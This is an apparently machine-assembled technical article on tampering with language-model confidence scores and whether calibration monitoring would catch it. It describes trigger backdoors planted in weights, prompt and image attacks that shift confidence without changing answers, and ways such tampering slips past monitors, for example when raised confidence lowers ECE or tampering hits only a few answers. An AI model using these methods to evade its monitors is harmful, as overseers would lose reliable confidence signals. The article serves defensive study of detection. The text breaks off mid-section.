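# Detecting tampered uncertainty in large language models, and whether calibration monitoring would catch it

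## What a model's confidence is and where it can be tampered with

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers a question by producing text one small piece (a token) at a time. Such a model can also supply a number for how likely its answer is to be right. This number is the model's confidence, and organisations use it to decide which answers to trust, which to withhold and which to hand to a person. Tampered uncertainty is confidence that someone has deliberately made higher or lower than the model's real chance of being right. The answers need not change at all. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, altered four language models so that a hidden cue in a question shifted their confidence and left the top answer in place, on medical exam questions among others. A check of accuracy would show nothing wrong with such a model.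 The obvious remedy is calibration monitoring, which means repeatedly comparing a deployed model's confidence with whether its answers proved right. Whether that would catch tampering depends on which measure of confidence the deployer can read, and on where and how widely the tampering acts. (The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. The provider trains or serves the model, and may be the same body.)

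Suppose a service that answers patients' questions about medicines sends answers with at least 80% confidence straight to the patient and holds the rest for a clinician. An attacker who raises the model's confidence gets wrong answers past the clinician. For example, a wrong dose that the model would have given at 55% confidence now has 92% and reaches the patient unreviewed. An attacker who lowers the confidence makes the service hold correct answers too. Patients wait longer, and clinicians face a long queue of mostly correct answers in which the wrong ones are harder to spot. The deployer may well lower the threshold to clear the backlog, which lets wrong answers through too.

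The medical service is invented, but companies already route work this way. In October 2026 OpenAI released a tool, described in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), that answers narrow questions with a probability or a choice from a list. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news summary of the launch, lists the document-storage company Box as an early user. Box uses the tool to classify business documents and sends "lower-confidence cases to reviewers". Datadog, a monitoring company, uses it to score the risk of commands written by an AI agent before they run. If someone tampered with the tool to lower those scores, a harmful command could run.

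### Three signals, and which of them services return

A deployer can read confidence from token probabilities, from stated confidence or from sampling agreement.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might output next. Services usually report the natural logarithm of this probability, called the logprob, so a logprob of −0.105 means a probability of about 90%. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve directly as confidence. Free text is harder because a right answer has many possible wordings, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased it another way. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer as fixed once the working is given. On that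 view, the uncertainty lies in which line of working the model follows, so the probability of the final letter reveals little of it.

Stated confidence is a figure the model writes in its answer, such as "80%". Any service that returns text can supply it. The deployer can ask for the figure along with the answer, or give the question and answer to a separate instance of the model and average several ratings. But the figure is generated text, and nothing forces it to match the model's internal probabilities.

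Sampling agreement needs only text as well. The deployer puts the same question *K* times and takes the most common answer. Its confidence is the share of the *K* answers that match it:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{number of answers equal to the most common one}}{K}$$

If seven out of ten sampled answers match, the confidence is 70%. Sampling *K* answers takes *K* times as much compute as a single answer, and with free text a person or program must judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. Biéchy and colleagues found that, on four reasoning models, stated confidence and rephrased questions offered little or no improvement over repeating the same question.

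Token probabilities have become harder to get. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 introduced GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, without them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove any request for logprobs unless reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A deployer may therefore still be able to get token probabilities from the first three, but only without reasoning. Access was already unreliable in the previous generation, even with reasoning off. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that several GPT-5 models then returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

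In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced logprobs for Google's Gemini models as a way to build more reliable applications. A developer later reported that requests to two Gemini 3 models had begun to fail from one day to the next (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing logprobs were a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

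This is a loss for deployers who relied on the signal. One of them, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, had to drop logprobs when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and asked whether anyone had another way to score confidence. Deployers that run an open-weight model on their own machines can still read the probabilities directly. Everyone else can fall back on stated confidence and sampling agreement. Sampling agreement is limited on GPT-6 Astra, which does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, so OpenAI decides how much repeated answers can vary.

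A new kind of service sells probabilities as its main output. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) compares tools from five companies, including OpenAI, that each return a score between 0 and 1. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked OpenAI's tool whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. It returned a probability of 0.0, with no explanation of how that number was produced.

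Such a number need not be a chance of being right. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation of a data company, describes a similar tool and recommends its scores for sending results to automated action, human review or a fallback. In its worked example the tool classifies a document as an invoice with probability 0.996 and reports a "confidence" of 0.976. Snowflake explains that the confidence reflects the spread over all three options and warns that the two values are not interchangeable. The published figures fit a simple formula:

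$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 3}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the three probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and ln 3 is its maximum for three options. The value 0.976 was never meant to match the share of right answers, so a deployer who compares them has no reason to expect them to agree.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*, a fraction *c* of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. The table below shows ten hypothetical answers from the medical service. The same seven are right in every column, and only the confidence changes.

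| Answer | Right? | Untampered | Raised | Lowered | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | no | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 7 | yes | 60% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 8 | yes | 60% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
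| 10 | no | 60% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| Sent out at the 80% threshold | | 5 (1 wrong) | 10 (3 wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.250 | 0.210 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with one point for each bin of answers grouped by confidence. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average confidence and the vertical axis shows its share of right answers. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The untampered model has one point on the diagonal, at (0.60, 0.60), and one slightly below it, at (0.90, 0.80), because it is slightly overconfident on those answers. Raising the confidence leaves a single point at (0.95, 0.70), well below the diagonal. Lowering it leaves a single point at (0.50, 0.70), above the diagonal, because the model is now underconfident.

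Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the untampered model, the sum is 5/10 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05.

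The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In the untampered column, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The three right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

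The last column matters most for detection because the tampering there improves the ECE. Someone has set every confidence to 70%, the model's overall accuracy, and the ECE has fallen to zero. But the confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and every answer now waits for a clinician. The Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.205 to 0.210, because it is the sum of two parts. Miscalibration falls from 0.005 to zero, while the mixing of right and wrong answers at the same confidence rises from 0.200 to 0.210.

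A model can also have the opposite fault, where its scores rank cases correctly but have the wrong values. Husain and Saha describe a tool that scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default of 0.50 catches none of the failures. An attacker can therefore defeat a threshold by shifting all the scores to one side of it without changing their order.

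Ten answers are far too few for a real check. If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, the share it gets right can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap.

### Ordinary overconfidence

Many untampered models are poorly calibrated, which makes tampering harder to detect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and asked each to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. On the plain version of the questions, 123 answers fell in that range, with an average stated confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain questions and mildly overconfident on a version that buried the relevant evidence.

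A larger gap appeared when a model had to forecast its own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its forecasts averaged a 61.7% chance of success, but it succeeded 10.3% of the time. The ECE of 0.513 is almost exactly the difference between those two figures, as one would expect if nearly all the error was overconfidence. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The test is harsh because a model that picks the problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. A forecast about a research problem also differs from confidence in a finished answer.

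Calibration also varies between models from the same company. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reported Brier scores from 0.103 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than earlier-generation Google models. Strong models were underconfident on questions that nobody could know the answer to. They defaulted to a 25% "I don't know" although their guesses were right far more often than that.

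Part of the overconfidence probably comes from training. After learning from text, models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that the trainers want. Biéchy and colleagues describe the result with a standard formula, in which the trained model's probability for a line of working *t* on a question *x* is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x)\; e^{R(x,t)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the probability before this training, *R* is the reward, and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the earlier model was split 60 to 40 between two answers and the first earns one more unit of reward than the second. With *β* = 1 the split becomes 80 to 20, and with *β* = 0.25 it becomes 99 to 1. Sampling agreement is then 99%, however likely the first answer is to be right. The formula describes an ideal result that training only approximates,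 but it explains why asking a reasoning model the same question many times can reveal so little doubt.

This background hides tampering that raises or lowers confidence. A model that already claims 98% leaves an attacker little room to raise its confidence, and little need to. In the GPT-5.6 Sol figures, confidence was 15.6 points above accuracy. An attacker could lower average confidence to about 67%, 15.6 points below accuracy, without changing the ECE for that group of answers. Almost every answer in the medical service would then fall below the threshold. To notice the change, a deployer would need to have measured the model before the tampering and to track the sign of the gap as well as its size.

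### Where tampering acts, and how widely

Someone can change a model's confidence through its weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt or other input, or the software that serves the model. In each place, the change can affect every input, only one subject or group of people, or only inputs that contain a trigger. A trigger is a feature that activates a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears. The table gives an example of each combination for the medical service.

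| | Every input | One subject or group | Only inputs with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Further training has raised confidence on all questions | Confidence drops only on questions about one drug, or from one group of patients | Confidence changes only when a question contains a certain phrase or has a certain style |
| **Prompt or input** | An altered standing instruction applies to every question | A planted document turns up only in searches about one drug | An altered instruction takes effect only when a certain phrase appears |
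| **Serving software** | The server rescales every probability it returns | The server rescales probabilities for one topic or one customer | The server rescales probabilities only when a certain string appears |

Different people can tamper with the weights, the prompt and the serving software. Changing the weights requires access to training, which the provider has, as does anyone who fine-tunes an open model and passes it on. Many more people can affect the prompt: the deployer's staff, the users, and the author of any web page or file the model reads. Whoever runs the servers controls the serving software, and that may be a hosting company that neither trained the model nor uses it.

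Where the tampering happens also affects which signals change. Rescaling the reported token probabilities on the server doesn't change the text, so stated confidence and sampling agreement stay the same. Lowering the temperature on the server makes repeated answers agree more often, but stated confidence may hardly change. Tampering with the weights can change all three signals, but it can also change the answers. If it flattens the probabilities over the answer options, the answers stay the same only if the service always picks the most probable option, and they vary more if it samples at random.

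Updates and faults can also cause changes in the same places. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded two of its GPT-6 models, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The company also regularly replaces the model it offers under the name chat-latest. A deployer who sees confidence shift on such a service has to consider an update or a fault before suspecting an attacker.

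## Experiments that tampered with confidence, and the defences they tried

In papers from 2024 and 2025, three research groups deliberately changed the confidence of machine learning models and recorded what happened to the answers. One group altered the weights of language models, and the other two altered the inputs, which were images in some experiments and prompts in others. All three also looked for defences, such as filtering the input or training the model further. None tried calibration monitoring, but several of their measurements give an idea of what it would have found.

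### Confidence that changes while the answer stays

Zeng and colleagues put their backdoor into the weights of four open language models from 2023 and 2024: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. When a question contained the trigger, the model's probabilities for the answer options moved closer to equal, but the option it originally rated most likely stayed slightly higher than the rest. On questions without the trigger, the altered models were about as accurate as before. The researchers planted the backdoor by training the models further on only 2,000 general multiple-choice questions.

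Each question had six options: four ordinary answers, "I don't know" and "none of the above". Confidence split equally among them would be about 17% each, so a model that would have given its answer at 90% confidence would still give that answer, but at little more than 17%. In the medical service, every such answer would wait for a clinician.

The trigger was a short inserted text, a slight change in the prompt's phrasing, or the prompt rewritten in Shakespearean English. With the inserted text, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions in three of the models and on 97.2% in Yi-34B. The other triggers gave similar results.

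A question counts as a success here if the trigger raises the model's uncertainty by any amount. Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways and reported the lower of the two success rates. One measure is the entropy of the probabilities, and the other is the size of the set produced by conformal prediction, a method that returns enough options to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. A larger set means more doubt. If a model puts 90% on one option and 2% on each of the other five, the entropy is 0.49. A trigger that moves the favourite to 88% and the others to 2.4% raises the entropy to 0.56, which is a success on the entropy measure. A trigger that makes all six options equally likely raises it to 1.79 and counts the same. On the conformal measure, a set that grows from one option to two counts as much as one that grows from one to six.

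A success rate of 100% therefore means that confidence moved in the intended direction on every question, but it doesn't show how far. The size of the shift matters more in practice, because it determines whether an answer crosses the threshold for review and how many questions with known answers an auditor would need to notice the change.

The backdoor carried over less well in Mistral-7B. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the training prompts had not, the success rate fell to 76.8%, while the other three models stayed at 100%. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam it fell to 57.2%, again much lower than in the other models. If the trigger had no effect and entropy rose or fell by chance, about half the questions would still count as successes (fewer for the size of the set, where a tie counts as a failure). So the backdoor may have had little effect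 in Mistral on medical questions, which are the ones that matter in the medical service example.

This attack leaves the model's confidence far below its accuracy, but only on questions that contain the trigger. The model would look ordinary on a reference set without the trigger. The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions. Zeng and colleagues consider free text much harder to attack this way, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure uncertainty there.

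Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, slightly altered images to change an image classifier's confidence without changing the class it chose. An image classifier is a smaller model than a language model, and it assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, with a probability for each. The attacks targeted two common designs, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), using photographs of objects and of German traffic signs. The mixed attack lowered confidence on images that the classifier got right and raised it on images that it got wrong. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

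| | Before | Lowered | Raised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (88.1% accurate): average confidence | 91.6% | 46.5% | 99.6% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50: ECE | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
| ViT (93.5% accurate): average confidence | 88.2% | 40.4% | 97.4% | 43.1% |
| ViT: ECE | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |

The mixed attack is the most damaging one possible in theory. If the classifier has accuracy *q* and chooses among *K* classes, a perfect version would give every wrong answer 100% confidence, so each would be off by 1. It would give every right answer the lowest confidence that the favourite among *K* classes can have, which is 1/*K*. The largest possible ECE is then

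$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For the ResNet-50 this comes to 0.991. The actual attack reached only 0.606 because the experimenters limited the number of attempts on each image. They also gave each image a random confidence target, which produced an ECE of 0.558. Random confidence scores look more ordinary than a long run of very low ones, so someone glancing at them is less likely to become suspicious, even though the scores are almost useless for telling which answers are right.

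Attacks that raise confidence are awkward for calibration monitoring because they can lower the ECE, as the column for raised confidence shows. The ViT's average confidence started 5.3 points below its accuracy. The attack moved it to 3.9 points above, and the ECE improved from 0.064 to 0.043. The same thing happened in four of the six combinations of classifier and image set. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports an even clearer case on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Raising the confidence of a classifier that had been trained to resist attacks reduced its ECE from 0.090 to 0.009. Another attack in the paper raised an ordinary classifier's ECE from 0.037 to 0.472, again without changing any labels. An alarm that responds only to a rising ECE would miss the attack that raised confidence, though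 it would catch the one on the ordinary classifier.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's output has to try many versions of the same image, which can leave a trace in the service's logs. Obadinma and colleagues needed 74 attempts on average to lower the ResNet-50's confidence on CIFAR-100, and 334 on Caltech-101, another set of object photographs. A deployer could look for such runs of nearly identical inputs. But the attacker can avoid leaving one by preparing the images on a different model and sending only the finished ones, though the effect is weaker. Images made for the ViT lowered the ResNet's average confidence from 91.6% to 78.0%, or to 72.9% when the attack used the ViT's weights.

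### Lowering the confidence that a model writes

The figures so far concern probabilities, but Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked stated confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, questions about common misconceptions and general reasoning questions, and later ran some of the attacks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They measured confidence in four ways: asking for it directly, asking for it after step-by-step reasoning, asking for a separate figure for each step, and averaging it over several sampled answers.

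Some attacks made small edits to the text, such as substituting synonyms, adding typing errors or removing words. Others added a fixed string of words to the standing instructions, where it affected every question. The attacker need not be the user. For example, Obadinma and Zhu describe a lawyer who uses a model to pick out relevant earlier cases, and an attacker who has edited the case database so that the model gives the relevant ones low confidence.

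The paper's headline result, a drop of up to 30% in average confidence, comes from a 29.5-point drop in one combination of model, question set and way of asking. Averaged over all the combinations, the same attack lowered stated confidence by 10.3 points in Llama-3-8B and by 1.6 points in GPT-3.5. Small edits to the question also had modest effects. Replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence by 5.8 points on average across the two models. It affected only 29% of the questions, but on those the average drop was 18.5 points, enough to take an answer from 90% to below the medical service's threshold.

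The effect of an attack depends heavily on how the deployer asks the model for its confidence. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence directly on medical questions, the attack that swapped, replaced or removed words lowered the average only from 93.7% to 92.3%. When it gave a figure for each step, the attack lowered the average from 63.6% to 52.9%. With the two simplest ways of asking, the same kind of edit lowered confidence by about 5 points when it was in the question and by 11.2 points when it was in the standing instructions. Deployers have good reason to guard those instructions, because a change there affects every user.

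Small edits to a question had little effect on stated confidence, partly because stated confidence depends so little on the question. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions one after another, starting with the most important. Even with most of the text gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level, while the answers changed more and more. Confidence that barely changes when the question disappears is hard to shift with a typo, but it is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Stated confidence did shift by very large amounts when the prompt simply told the model to change how it expressed confidence. Someone who can edit the model's standing instructions may therefore not need a sophisticated attack.

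### Changed answers as a trace

Many of these attacks on stated confidence also changed the answers. The backdoor and the altered images did not, because they were designed to keep the model's top choice. Substituting synonyms in the question changed 22% of the answers that had been right and 35% of those that had been wrong. Swapping, replacing and removing words changed 42% and 74%, respectively. Accuracy falls by less than these numbers suggest, since some wrong answers become right. But in the combination with the 29.5-point drop, every answer that had been right changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would have caught the attack long before anyone looked at calibration.

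Changed answers, though, are weaker evidence of tampering than they seem. Obadinma and Zhu ran a control that added random words about confidence to the standing instructions. They also tested a variant of their attack that uses natural-sounding sentences instead of a string of odd words. The table gives averages over all question sets and ways of asking.

| Added to the standing instructions | Fall in average confidence | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
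|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| Random words | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Natural-sounding sentences | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| **GPT-3.5** | | | |
| Random words | 0.8 points | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| Optimised words | 1.6 points | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| Natural-sounding sentences | 6.7 points | 6.5% | 25.9% |

Random words in the prompt changed nearly half of Llama-3-8B's right answers but barely changed its confidence. Many changed answers may therefore mean only that a small model is unstable and someone has cluttered its prompt. In GPT-3.5, the natural-sounding sentences lowered confidence the most but changed right answers only slightly more often than random words did. A deployer who waited for answers to change would probably have missed the most effective of the three kinds of edit. Obadinma and Zhu also tested versions of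 their edits that targeted only confidence, and found that a model's vulnerability did not depend strongly on whether its answer changed.

The attacks did leave two other traces. Afterwards the models were noticeably underconfident, which is unusual for language models. A calibration check could detect this if it records whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The models' stated confidence also matched their token probabilities less closely than before, but a deployer can check this only if the service still returns token probabilities.

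### What the defences recovered

The simplest defence is to screen the input for anything odd. Zeng and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B with a filter called ONION, which uses a second language model to find and delete words that make a sentence less predictable. The attack still succeeded on 98% of the questions. They tested the filter only on the inserted-text trigger, which a word filter has the best chance of finding because, unlike a prompt in Shakespearean English, it contains specific words to delete.

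Obadinma and Zhu tested two filters on prompts that had lowered a model's confidence. One screened prompts by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the other was LLM-Guard, a tool that checks prompts for unsafe content. In most cases, both filters let most of the prompts through. They used the natural-sounding version of the attack because it is harder to filter, so the result doesn't show that such filters would miss the cruder version, which uses strings of odd words.

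Detectors for altered images fared somewhat better, but they too lost much of their power. Obadinma and colleagues scored three of them on a scale where 100 means ranking every altered image above every untouched one and 50 is no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored between 90 and 100 against a standard attack that changes the label. They scored between 54 and 90 when the same method lowered confidence and kept the label, and between 52 and 78 when it raised confidence. But on traffic signs, when the attacker had used the classifier's weights, one detector still scored 95 against lowered confidence and 99 against raised confidence.

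Other defences change the input in the hope of breaking the attack. Obadinma and Zhu tested paraphrasing the prompts and, separately, SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Both defences come from work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Neither worked, and both did harm by changing the stated confidence on untampered questions. Paraphrasing changed it on between 34% and 92% of them, depending on the question set and the way of asking, and SmoothLLM on between 72% and 100%. In one case, paraphrasing raised average confidence by 24.8 points when there was no attack.

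Paraphrasing a tampered prompt can lower confidence further because a model's stated confidence shifts with the prompt's wording, which is the weakness the attack exploits. A defence that rewords every prompt therefore adds a second disturbance to the attacker's. On medical questions asked directly, average confidence after paraphrasing a tampered prompt was 34.5 points below its original level. The attack alone never lowered it by more than 13.6 points on any of the three question sets when the model answered directly, so the defence did more damage than the attack in this case.

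Zeng and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the altered Mistral-7B on another 2,000 clean examples so that its probabilities would match the original model's, but the attack still succeeded on 100% of the questions. This is perhaps because clean questions don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly target the model's response to it. Pruning, which removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, worked best of the three defences and lowered the success rate to 76.8%. By the paper's definition of success, uncertainty still rose on about three questions in four.

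Obadinma and colleagues compared a longer list of defences for image classifiers, all against the mixed attack. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline recalibration | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Training on standard attack images | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
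| Training on images with shifted confidence | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Scores that mislead the attacker | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling and spline recalibration are ordinary ways to correct a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides all of the model's raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean data. Spline recalibration fits a smooth curve for the same purpose. Both improved calibration before the attack but generally offered no protection during it. The mixed attack gives right answers low confidence and wrong answers high confidence, and temperature scaling can't correct this because it uses the same constant for every answer. Spline recalibration did help on Caltech-101, where the ECE after the attack was 0.104 with it and 0.397 without any defence, so its value depends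 heavily on the data.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attack images so that it learns to withstand them, recovered part of the loss but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine points. Three classifiers from a public ranking of attack-resistant models were less affected by attack, with an ECE between 0.21 and 0.25 afterwards. However, they were already badly calibrated before it (0.14 to 0.19) and were right only 62% to 69% of the time.

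The two most successful defences in the table rely on assumptions that may not hold for a language model. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, assumes that the classifier is accurate, so low confidence is likely to be the attacker's work. It moves low values up into a narrower, higher range. This is reasonable for a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, but it would hide real uncertainty in a model that is often wrong on hard questions. In the medical service, the deployer's own defence would then help the wrong dose reach the patient. The other defence adjusts the reported scores to mislead an attacker whose search relies on them. It would probably do little against images that the attacker had prepared on another model, and it cannot undo a backdoor that is already in the weights.

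None of these lists includes calibration monitoring. The closest substitute is the ECE that Obadinma and colleagues measured after their attacks. It rose from 0.05 to 0.54, which would be hard to overlook if someone knew the right answers. But the attacker had altered every image. If the attacker had altered only one image in fifty, the ResNet-50's average confidence would have fallen by about 0.9 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

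Attackers can also exploit the monitoring itself. Emde and colleagues point out that the operator of a safety-critical system may withdraw a model when its calibration looks abnormal. An attacker who wants the system offline could then spoil its calibration on purpose, and defences that protect only accuracy would not prevent this. Their example is a lender that uses a model to estimate customers' risk of default. In the medical service, an attacker could lower the model's confidence until the monitor raised a correct alarm and staff switched the service off. Anyone who deploys calibration monitoring therefore also needs a plan for responding to alarms, such as sending all answers to clinicians for a time.

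### A guarantee for smoothed image classifiers

Emde and colleagues also developed certified calibration, a method that calculates how bad calibration could become under any change to the images up to a given size. This is a stronger assurance than a defence having worked in a test. The method applies to image classifiers that use smoothing. In their experiments, a smoothed classifier processed 100,000 copies of each image, each with different random noise, and combined the results. A small change to the image makes little difference among so much noise, and earlier researchers had used this to derive two guarantees for each image. Within a certain radius, no change to the image can alter the chosen class, and the confidence must stay between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Because the guarantees rest on random samples, they have a small chance of being wrong, set at 0.1% in these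 experiments.

The worst possible Brier score follows directly. Since the attacker can't change which answers are right, the most harmful option is to push every right answer down to its lower limit and every wrong answer up to its upper limit:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\right]$$

For example, a model might give a right answer 90% confidence, with limits of 80% and 95%, and a wrong answer 60%, with limits of 45% and 75%. The Brier score for the two answers is (0.01 + 0.36)/2 = 0.185. By lowering the first confidence to 80% and raising the second to 75%, an attacker could increase the score to at most (0.04 + 0.5625)/2 = 0.301, and this bound is exact.

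The worst ECE is harder to find because a small shift in confidence can move an answer into another bin, where its error may add to the errors of other answers or cancel them out. The calculation has to choose a bin and a confidence for every answer at once. Emde and colleagues solve this problem approximately. Their solver found larger errors than two simpler methods did, but it can still miss the maximum, so the true worst case may be higher than the number it returns. Calling the ECE result "certified" therefore slightly overstates the guarantee.

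The results also weaken quickly as the permitted change grows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, models with standard adversarial training had a worst-case ECE of about 0.11 for changes of size 0.05, where size is the overall length of the change across all pixel values. For changes of size 1.0, the worst case was 0.56, and only 35% to 38% of the images had a prediction that was both right and certain to stay the same. Training the models on images chosen to spoil calibration lowered the worst case at that size to 0.47. This is an improvement, but a guarantee that the ECE will not exceed 0.47 would not reassure many deployers.

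None of this carries over to the language models in the other experiments. Emde and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their guarantee depends on numerical inputs that an attacker can change by a small, measurable amount. It isn't obvious how to measure the size of a change in an instruction's wording. The guarantee also covers only one particular model, so it no longer applies if someone retrains the weights, as Zeng and colleagues did. It also doesn't cover a server that rescales the confidence after the model calculates it.

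### Older models, and confidence raised instead of lowered

The language models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model of the kind that now dominates. This limits how far the results apply to current services. The backdoor that Zeng and colleagues built flattened the probabilities of the option letters, but these reveal little about a reasoning model's uncertainty. The backdoor might fail on such a model, or an attacker might have to target its reasoning steps and risk changing the answer.

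Larger and newer models were only sometimes more resistant to edits to the question. When Obadinma and Zhu swapped, replaced and removed words, stated confidence fell by about 10 points in Llama-3-8B and by 4.7 in the much larger Llama-3-70B. But it fell by 4.8 points in GPT-4o, barely less than the drop of about 5 in GPT-3.5. The edits also changed 13% of GPT-4o's correct answers. These averages are too small and inconsistent to support a forecast for models two generations later.

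The larger gap is that every attack on a language model in these papers tried to lower its confidence, whereas a wrong answer given with high confidence is more dangerous for the medical service. Obadinma and Zhu write that attacks can also raise confidence, but have less room to do so because the models already state high confidence. That is true of GPT-3.5 when it states its confidence directly, at about 94%. It is much less true when the model gives a figure for each step, because average confidence on medical questions was then only about 60% in both of the main models.

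The image experiments suggest that raising a model's confidence is feasible but slower than lowering it. Starting from images at about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 attempts to lower the ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For the ViT, the figures were 20 and 884, and even then its average confidence only reached 97%. But an attacker who can retrain the weights does not have to search image by image, so these counts are weak evidence of how hard it would be to build a backdoor that makes a language model overconfident.

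## What a calibration check can detect in principle

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would tamper with only a small share of the answers, rather than all of them as in the image experiments. Whether a calibration check catches this tampering depends largely on how many answers the auditor has labelled as right or wrong. A short calculation gives the number needed.

### Why rare tampering takes so many labels

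If tampering changes confidence by *g* on a share *q* of the traffic and leaves the answers the same, the model's average confidence changes by *q* × *g*. For example, a 50-point drop in confidence on one answer in ten lowers the average by only 5 points.

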